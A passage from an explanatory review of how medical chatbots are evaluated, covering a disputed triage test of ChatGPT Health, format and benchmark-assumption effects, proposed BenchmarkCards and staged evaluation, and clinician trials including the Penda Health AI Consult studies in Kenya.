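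That last result suggests building simulators from data about real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a way to measure how well simulators cover the range of real behaviour. The work covered only coding and writing tasks, where 24 simulators fell far short of that range. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviours was a first step towards closing the gap.

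Researchers often check a simulator by asking whether it seems believable. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of chatbots that respond to health misinformation, three annotators rated how well simulated users matched their assigned health literacy and beliefs, giving an average of 3.87 out of 5. A believable simulated patient may still be a bad predictor of what real patients do. A good actor could play the woman with the clot without helping anyone estimate how many real patients would forget to mention their calf. For a medical simulator, it is more important to check whether real people struggle with the same cases as simulated patients, as Bean and colleagues did.

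Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for certifying safety. If a chatbot misses a blood clot when a simulated patient is cooperative and answers every question clearly, it will probably miss one with a real patient too. But finding the clot in that simulation is weak evidence of how the chatbot would handle someone who is frightened or vague.

### A scripted test of ChatGPT Health

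Scripted messages avoid the problem of an unrealistic patient model, but researchers still have to decide what the patient says and how the chatbot may answer. Those decisions were the subject of a dispute in 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it recommended the right level of care, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

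The study used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as blood tests. It tested each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, giving 960 responses. The conditions varied whether the patient was a man or a woman and Black or white, whether the message included a statement about cost, transport or work, and whether it included a friend's opinion, such as that the problem was nothing serious.

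Every message ended with the same instructions. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information provided, explain its answer in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

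News reports highlighted the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about just two illnesses: an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The team later added four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health triaged all of them correctly.

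| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only | Under-triaged, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six illnesses, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which illnesses the team chose. The asthma failure is still worrying, because ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

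ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake, recommending too much care in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home. Some of these errors are debatable. When patients with a sore throat reported a negative test for strep bacteria, it always advised staying at home. Without the test result, it told 13 of 16 patients to see a doctor within two days, which was wrong according to the answer key. But a doctor might also want to rule out strep, so removing the test result arguably changed the correct answer.

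Scripts work well for measuring the effect of a single sentence. In the borderline cases, 3.3% of responses departed from the usual recommendation, and adding a friend's opinion raised that share to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but it had too little data to rule one out.

The most disturbing result involved suicidal patients, for whom ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line's number. In one scenario, the patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but never when it also included normal blood tests. Across seven scenarios with two versions each, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. Objections to the four-letter scale matter little here, because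 this result depends only on whether the banner appeared.

### The effect of the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* had made a similar point before publication, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The reviewer found the prompts unlike anything a patient would write, suggested letting the model answer freely, and questioned a major claim based on four emergency vignettes. The reviewer also noted that the study did not really amount to 960 tests if the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers.

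Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the scoring reproducible. They agreed that forcing the model to answer with a letter might change how it hedges, and added this to the paper's limitations. They also argued that tidy, complete messages make the task easier, so real users would probably do no better. They do not seem to have published a formal reply to the criticism that followed.

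The most detailed criticism came from Macquarie University in Sydney, and its conclusions changed between versions. The first version, from March 2026, attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' ability. Five leading models answered 17 new scenarios, first under the original restrictions and then as patient-style messages with no restrictions. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, from about 64% to 70%. In further tests of the asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed nearly the same pattern, but two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

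However, LLMs had written those 17 scenarios under a doctor's direction, and the ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than the original. The later version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), used the original 60 vignettes without the added statements about friends or obstacles to care. An LLM rewrote each vignette as a patient might, keeping all the facts, and a physician reviewed the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six leading models then answered in four formats.

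| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The gain from natural conversation disappeared on these vignettes. Accuracy was lowest for patient-style messages with free-text answers and highest for the same messages when the answer had to be a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say the evidence doesn't support the general form of their earlier claim.

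The high rate of under-triage in free text comes partly from the scale, which has no letter for "today". C allows up to 48 hours, and D means immediately. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two LLM judges scored only the main recommendation and usually chose C. When the models had to choose a letter themselves, they picked D every time. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage were scored as C.

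About 60% of all free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But advice that depends on a meter reading is safe only if the patient owns a meter, uses it and acts on the reading, and tests on models alone cannot establish whether these conditions hold.

The format doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health did so badly on asthma. Given the original prompt with test results, the six models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in all 12 trials, but ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The prompt was essentially the same, so the difference must come from the model, how OpenAI set up the product, the added statements or chance. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The Macquarie team could not test the product itself because OpenAI did not offer it in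 Australia.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison for their 17% is ChatGPT Health's error rate on the four emergency vignettes without added statements, which was 25% (one mistake). That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was, because one of its three correct answers was for asthma without test results, where it chose D without added statements but C in the other 15 conditions.

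The answer key is also disputed. The three physicians in the original study cited guidelines to support their view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, but the physician who reviewed the models' answers for the Macquarie team did not agree. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, so the headline figure depends heavily on who is right. The fairest reading is that ChatGPT Health had a specific weakness in January 2026 with emergencies that develop gradually, at least by the original physicians' standard, and that the study could not show how common such failures are.

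Later tests still find under-triage, though less of it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers three newer chatbots' answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 8% of responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also used single messages and four lettered answer choices. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health's answers to the same vignette and found its stated confidence similarly uninformative.

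### Starting before the complaint is clear

Even the patient-style messages in the Macquarie test contained every relevant fact and ended with a question about how soon the patient should be seen. Real conversations may start with much less information. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a vague or misleading complaint and a usable description of the problem. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which provides much of the information they need for a diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

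To test how models handle this stage, they wrote four vignettes, each as a series of short messages with spelling mistakes. Most of the vignettes begin with something that sounds harmless.

| Opening message | What the patient reveals later | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| "My stomach hurts and feel naseuaous" | He is 60 and the pain is in his upper abdomen, so it could be his heart | To drink and go to sleep |
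| "chest hurt" | The patient is 25 and has a stabbing pain on breathing in | None |
| "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" | The patient has diabetes, skipped an insulin dose and is breathing strangely | To go to sleep |
| "leg sore maybe pulled it" | One calf is swollen after a long journey, and the patient takes contraceptives | To massage it and go to work |

The team separately scored whether the model gathered the facts that determine urgency, corrected a risky plan, recommended a suitable level of care, and gave the patient a summary to read to a clinician. A single mark for the final answer would hide differences in these behaviours, because a model can recommend the right care after giving advice that might have led the patient to end the conversation.

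In July 2026, three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude went through all four scripts twice. The first time, they received only the patient's messages. The second time, they also received a general instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, challenge unsafe plans, direct the patient to suitable care and give a summary.

Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The exception was the chest pain case, where the opening message was alarming enough that every model started with warning signs and questions. In the calf case, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a clot. With the instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, and the number of conversations with a summary for a clinician rose from 0 to 10.

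The models were better at responding to danger once the patient had mentioned it. Even without the instruction, they corrected 8 of the 9 risky plans. In the one failure, a model took the message "im foing to drink and sleep" to mean drinking water.

A weakness of these scripts is that the patient reveals the diabetes in the third message whether or not the model asks. The team therefore ran the vomiting and calf cases again with a simulated patient that gave medical facts only in response to questions. The long journey came up in all six calf conversations. But the diabetes, the most important thing to ask about, came up before the patient was due to reveal it in only one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it, even though the instruction made the models ask questions first.

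The study had four cases and one run per condition, so it can't show how often this happens in real use. The instruction also asked for the behaviours that the team then scored, so part of the improvement only shows that the models followed the instruction. Every case except perhaps the chest pain was potentially serious, so there was no penalty for questioning someone at length about a trivial complaint.

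Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a compromise between a fixed script and a simulated user. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, and the model would receive each answer only if it asked the relevant question. This would let the model take a history without another LLM playing the patient. It would also make results easier to repeat, although the researchers would have to anticipate the model's questions.

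None of these methods covers a patient who stops reading, because a script carries on regardless and a simulated patient receives the whole reply. When Hua and colleagues sent the food-poisoning message to ChatGPT itself, the reply asked about major medical conditions only near the end, after advice about fluids and bland food and a list of warning signs. Someone who felt very ill might have closed the chat before reaching that question.

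## How much of the gap a better benchmark could close

A test that scores only what the chatbot wrote can't account for patients who close the chat early. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that every medical benchmark has a limit of this kind. They consider benchmarks necessary but insufficient for predicting how a model will perform in use. They attribute the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use (the evaluation–deployment gap) to unstated assumptions about how people use the model, and say that better benchmarks can remove only some of these assumptions.

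### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Task assumptions are about whether the test conversation resembles the real one. MedQA, for example, assumes that a trained writer describes the patient and that the model receives everything in one message. Researchers can test such assumptions with conversation data alone, by comparing the benchmark's items with what patients type and what the model replies. The hypothesis they test is

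P(prompt, reply) in the benchmark = P(prompt, reply) in use

where P is how often each combination occurs. If the real conversations clearly differ, the assumption fails.

Outcome assumptions are about what happens after the model replies. For example, scoring a model's diagnosis in a benchmark relies on the assumption that the user will accept it. Testing this assumption requires data on what people do, which a set of conversations doesn't contain. Raman and colleagues give two examples of each type of assumption.

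| Assumption | Type | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' wording resembles patients' wording | Task | A sample of real messages |
| One message is enough | Task | Conversations with several turns |
| The model's answer is the final decision | Outcome | An experiment in which users decide |
| The proxy outcome tracks the real one | Outcome | Published evidence linking the two, or a new trial |

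A proxy outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. For example, health workers in a Nigerian trial approved of an LLM's help but did not get better at choosing which patients to test. The two types overlap, and the team accepts that some assumptions need both kinds of data.

### Splitting the gap in the Oxford trial

Raman and colleagues express the gap as a sum with one term per assumption:

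deployment performance − benchmark performance ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

Each Γ (gamma) is the change in the score when researchers drop one assumption and keep the others. A fall in the score makes Γ negative, but the team reports it without the minus sign.

They applied this to the Oxford trial. The score is the share of cases in which the model or the user named a relevant condition.

| Who writes the query | Turns | Who gives the final answer | Score | Fall |
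|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One | Model | 95% | |
| Participants | One | Model | 83% | 12 points |
| Participants | Several | Model | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants | Several | Participants | 34% | 30 points |

The two task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points (12 + 19), and the outcome assumptions account for the other 30. The team concludes that changes to benchmarks can close only about half the gap.

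Closing the gap here means making the benchmark better at predicting how useful a chatbot is to people. A benchmark that used participants' wording and several turns of conversation would have given the Oxford chatbots 64% instead of 95%. The lower score is more realistic, but patients benefit only if developers use it to improve the chatbot or buyers use it to reject a bad one.

The two middle figures are less certain than the outer ones. The paper describes their calculation in two sentences and gives the details only in its code. The fall from 83% to 64% is also surprising, because extra turns give people a chance to add symptoms they had left out. One possible reason is that models do worse when information arrives in pieces, an effect that Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) cite in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. Another is that models name more conditions when asked for a list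 than in ordinary conversation. In that case, some of the 19-point fall comes from the request rather than the number of turns.

There is separate evidence that models are weak at interviewing patients. In a test reported in *MedRoundsQA* (2026), LLMs and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patients over 20 turns. The physicians correctly diagnosed an average of 29 of 60 difficult cases, compared with 16 for the LLMs. A benchmark can detect this weakness without recruiting patients.

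### How the order changes the shares

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each contribution depends on the order in which researchers drop the assumptions. The total for the two task assumptions is unaffected by order only if both come before the outcome assumptions, although Raman and colleagues say it is the same in any order.

In the team's figures, the model identified a relevant condition in 64% of cases and participants did so in 34%, so about 53% of the model's successes carried over to the participants' answers. Suppose the same share would carry over if the model had started from the doctors' full description. As a rough estimate, letting participants decide would then lower the score from 95% to about 50%, and the change in wording and turns would lower it further to 34%.

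| Order | Task assumptions | Outcome assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Task first | 31 points | 30 points |
| Outcome first | 16 points | 45 points |
| Average of the two | 24 points | 37 points |

On this calculation, a developer who solved every task problem would raise the participants' score from 34% to about 50%, rather than the 65% that adding back the 31 points would suggest. The 53% is only an estimate, because some participants may have thought of the right condition without the chatbot's help.

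The average in the last row is a simple case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. The rule averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of introducing the causes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a finance paper, describes it as a way around the same problem in economic forecasts, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies it to changes in the performance of AI models. But researchers need a score for every combination of assumptions. Three assumptions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and people have to make the decisions in four of them. The published analysis uses four combinations, and people make the decisions in only one.

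The order of changes also matters in real data, such as the triage results of Fraile Navarro and colleagues for two wordings and two answer formats. Switching from the original wording with a lettered answer to patient-style wording with a free-text answer lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Changing the wording first adds 2.6 points, but changing it after the answer format subtracts 1.9 points. Though these differences are small, the order determines whether the new wording appears to help or harm accuracy.

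Raman and colleagues say they want only a rough ranking of which assumptions to test first, which is a reasonable aim. They say an assumption matters if its contribution is large along several paths, but they report only one path, so we can't yet tell from their figures which assumptions qualify.

### The remaining 30 points

The outcome share is what remains of the 61 points after subtracting the 31, and nobody measured it directly. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, an article for a wider audience, attribute all of it to whether patients follow the model's advice. But some participants may have missed the right suggestion or failed to recognise it. The scoring also favoured the models' longer lists, and a fairer rule would remove that part of the gap even if people behaved the same way.

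The German trial by Kopka and colleagues comes closer to isolating how people respond to advice, because everyone saw advice based on the complete case. But it measured what care people chose, not which conditions they named, so it can't supply the missing figure for Oxford.

The claim that benchmarks can close half the gap is also based on only one of the trial's two measures. On the other, disposition, the models alone were right in 56% of cases and participants in 44%, a gap of only 12 points. Raman and colleagues quote both figures but don't estimate how much of this gap a better benchmark could close.

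The chatbot's design could also change the split. A chatbot that asks good questions would obtain more of the missing facts, which would reduce the task share. It could then give a shorter, more accurate list of suggestions, which would make the user's choice easier and reduce the outcome share. A benchmark that rewards good questions might therefore improve people's decisions even though it can't measure those decisions.

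Sayres and colleagues, at Google, built a chatbot to ask clarifying questions. In their study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with it and with an ordinary version of Gemini, in random order. The chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. Conversations about symptoms lasted 5.0 turns on average instead of 3.3, and participants answered the chatbot's questions more often. They rated it as more helpful but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study did not measure whether participants made better decisions.

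Layout also mattered. In an earlier round of interviews, the questions came with long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The team later put the answer in a separate column, so the questions stood alone in the conversation.

A model that asks more questions doesn't always ask the right ones. Even with the instruction from Hua and colleagues to ask questions before advising, only one of three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

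### BenchmarkCards

The first remedy that Raman and colleagues propose is a form called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in one part once, with facts about how they built the test. Anyone who wants to use a model then fills in the other part for their own setting. The team completed a card for the Oxford study, treating the test of the models alone as the benchmark and the public's use of them as the deployment. It reads, in shortened form:

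| Question | Type | Benchmark | Does this hold in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | | Testing whether an LLM can name conditions and dispositions | Patients use the LLM as a medical assistant |
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Seven doctors, with 24 years' experience on average, wrote or reviewed them | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Task | Yes | Partly, because patients may omit or misreport facts |
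| One turn or several? | Task | One | No, there are several |
| Is the LLM's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | How often the LLM is right | No, the result depends on what users do with the answer |

A hospital choosing a tool for its surgeons would fill in the last column differently. Surgeons can write careful summaries, so the assumption of complete information might be true for them, but they would still make the final decision themselves.

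A buyer can also compare cards to find the benchmark closest to the intended use. For a symptom chatbot, HealthBench would match better than MedQA because its items are conversations, but it too measures nothing after the model's reply. If no benchmark matches well, the buyer can at least see that from the cards before relying on a score.

Some practitioners may feel they already know all this. Raman and colleagues reply that people may know that patients write differently from doctors without knowing whether that matters more than the number of turns. This is a good argument for measuring how much each mismatch contributes to the gap, but the card records the same "no" whether a mismatch accounts for one point or thirty.

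The team suggests that conferences require a card with every new benchmark and that websites hosting benchmarks display the cards. There is no sign so far that benchmark developers have adopted the card, which the paper describes as "proposed but not validated".

An older form with the same name has been developed further. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) proposed a template for describing a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring, risks and licence. They interviewed 10 potential users, most of whom thought it would help them choose and understand benchmarks, and received comments from 25 benchmark authors on draft cards. The template has fields for limitations and unsuitable uses, but none for who makes the final decision.

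*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM software that fills in such cards from papers and online repositories. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that uses the resulting cards and covers 635 benchmarks.

Their findings suggest that the newer card will struggle if completing it is voluntary. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the information the tool is meant to find was available. Reuel and colleagues also note that developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. The newer card's six questions are short enough to add to an existing template, which may be more realistic than a separate document.

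### Staged evaluation

The second remedy, staged evaluation, tests the assumptions before release. It has five steps, most of which can keep a system from advancing.

1. **Compare the card with the planned use.** The team runs a benchmark and notes which of its assumptions fail. Nothing stops the system here, but many mismatches mean that its score is weak evidence.
2. **Collect data on the task assumptions.** For a symptom chatbot, this could be a sample of patients' messages and conversations. The system can't move on without them.
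3. **Test the task assumptions.** If performance falls sharply, the developers have to improve the model, perhaps with more data on the cases it gets wrong. It continues only when the remaining falls are small.
4. **Rank the outcome assumptions.** Experts decide which could matter most and look for published evidence. An important assumption without such evidence has to go to the next step.
5. **Test the most important outcome assumptions.** This takes behavioural studies or randomised trials. If users ignore good advice, the developers can change the model or add something like a reminder. If a proxy turns out to be poor, they can find a better one or measure patients' health directly. Release follows once the remaining fall is small enough.

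Testing of the Oxford chatbots would probably have stopped at the third step, since their score had already fallen from 95% to 64% before users made any decision. Stopping there would spare a developer a large trial of a chatbot that isn't ready.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from the intended setting. This is optimistic, because a team needs about 100 queries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 83%. With ten of each, it would usually find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the assumption holds.

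Realistic conversations also require real people to use the chatbot. Asking them afterwards what they would do next takes little extra work, at least with written cases. For a chatbot aimed at the public, it may therefore make sense to test some assumptions about outcomes at the third step instead of the fifth.

Another weakness is that the evaluating team decides how small a fall must be to pass, so a company testing its own product can choose a threshold that the product will meet. Raman and colleagues compare their steps to the phases of drug trials, but in the US the regulator sets strict rules for those trials.

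Even a gap of zero doesn't show that a chatbot is safe. If the Oxford participants had chosen the right level of care as often as the models did, the gap would have disappeared, but they would still have been wrong in 44% of cases. The procedure therefore also needs a minimum score and a comparison with people who have no chatbot. Participants in the Oxford control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did, which can't be inferred from the gap between 95% and 34%.

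Raman and colleagues give no example of a developer or hospital that has followed all five steps. The general idea of moving from cheap tests to expensive ones has wider support. *MedRoundsQA*, for instance, recommends using interactive benchmarks before costly studies with people.

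## Trials with clinicians and patients

Participants in the Oxford trial had no medical training, and they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions from a chatbot's reply. Doctors and other health workers should find this easier. So the third premise in the argument for medical chatbots, that people can draw out a model's competence and act on it, might hold for professionals even if it fails for the public. Trials in working clinics can also test the fourth premise, that better decisions improve people's health.

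### Physicians with written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 can't have seen them in training. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google or UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

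The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored a median of 92%.

This looks like the Oxford result with better-trained users, although these physicians had the whole case on the screen and could have pasted it into the chat. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of chat logs from physicians in a trial. Some entered the entire case, while others copied parts of it or typed short searches, and no approach was associated with higher scores. The physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test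 any of these explanations, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), also led by Goh, reports a trial of 92 physicians that ran until April 2024. Its five cases were about decisions in patient care, which often have no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to show a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to come back, while repeat scans may be best for someone with little time left to live. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, with an estimated difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

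Some of that gain came from longer answers, which scored higher. The graders gave points for correct statements and deducted none for wrong ones. After adjustment for length, the difference was 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a hospital press release, said that these physicians had "made safer decisions", but the trial's ratings of harm don't support this. The graders saw a potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

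GPT-4 is now several generations old, and trials of doctors using newer models are scarce. Barone and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 published cases with AMIE, a Google system built for medical conversations, or with ordinary search tools. The clinicians' lists of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 51.7% of cases with AMIE and 44.4% with search tools. Physicians also did better with GPT-5.4 in the NOHARM experiment mentioned earlier. Another AMIE study from 2026 compared the system with 21 primary care doctors over 100 simulated series of visits and found its treatment decisions no worse than theirs, but it didn't test how doctors perform when they use AMIE.

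Professionals therefore seem to benefit more from these models than the public does. Their gain varies with the task, and a model's score when tested alone predicts it poorly.

### A safety net for clinical officers in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often has no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult to catch these officers' mistakes. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

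The current version runs automatically when an officer finishes typing in a field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours with a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, although the officer still makes the decision.

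Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it "on any other day".

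In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tool reduced errors overall, using 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and marked clinically meaningful errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees are co-authors.

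| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The two columns together imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%.

These reductions reflect both the software and a campaign to get clinicians to act on its alerts, which ran during the period the table covers. In the first month, before the campaign, clinicians left many red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then appointed a champion for the tool in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers in resolving red alerts. After that, 20% of visits in the group with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, while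 the figure stayed at 40% in the other group, where the software worked out the alerts but didn't show them.

The way the panel measured errors is a bigger concern. The physicians saw only the record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better records. A clinician who asked the same questions as before but wrote down more of the answers would appear to make fewer errors. Errors fell most in history-taking, the category that depends most on how much the clinician writes down. Disagreement within the panel is less of a problem. Two physicians reading the same record agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error, but random disagreement tends to obscure a difference between groups rather than create one.

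Penda also called patients eight days after their visit. Of those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

### The randomised trial

A second study, designed to measure patient outcomes, began four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

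The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the researchers nor the physicians knew which group the patient's clinical officer was in.

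Physicians rated the officers' written work in a sample of 2,000 visits. The odds of a good rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

Patients' outcomes didn't clearly improve. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both.

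The trial also recorded how officers responded to the tool's most serious warnings, the red alerts. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's choice justified in 28.4% of cases.

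If the reviewers are right, officers didn't follow much of the tool's good advice, so the third premise failed among professionals. Penda had offered incentives to use the tool in its earlier campaign, but the trial team deliberately added none. However, the reviewers only read about patients whom the officers had met. An officer may have had a good reason to depart from the advice that never made it into the notes, such as a drug the patient couldn't afford.

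Some more specific measures of care showed no improvement either. Among patients with a fever, officers made the right decision about antibiotics, which sometimes meant withholding them, in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients with the tool and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, and the antibiotic comparison covers only 315 patients. Still, they suggest that the finding of "better diagnoses and plans" is stronger evidence of how the notes read to a reviewer than of what the officers did.

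### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

In the raw figures, slightly more treatments failed with the tool, but the odds ratio of 0.77 means the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Judging by their list of patients by clinic, the reason may be that the two groups were spread very unevenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

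If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a raw comparison partly compares clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 failed (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 failed (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 failed (1.3%) |
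| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 failed (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 failed (2.0%) |

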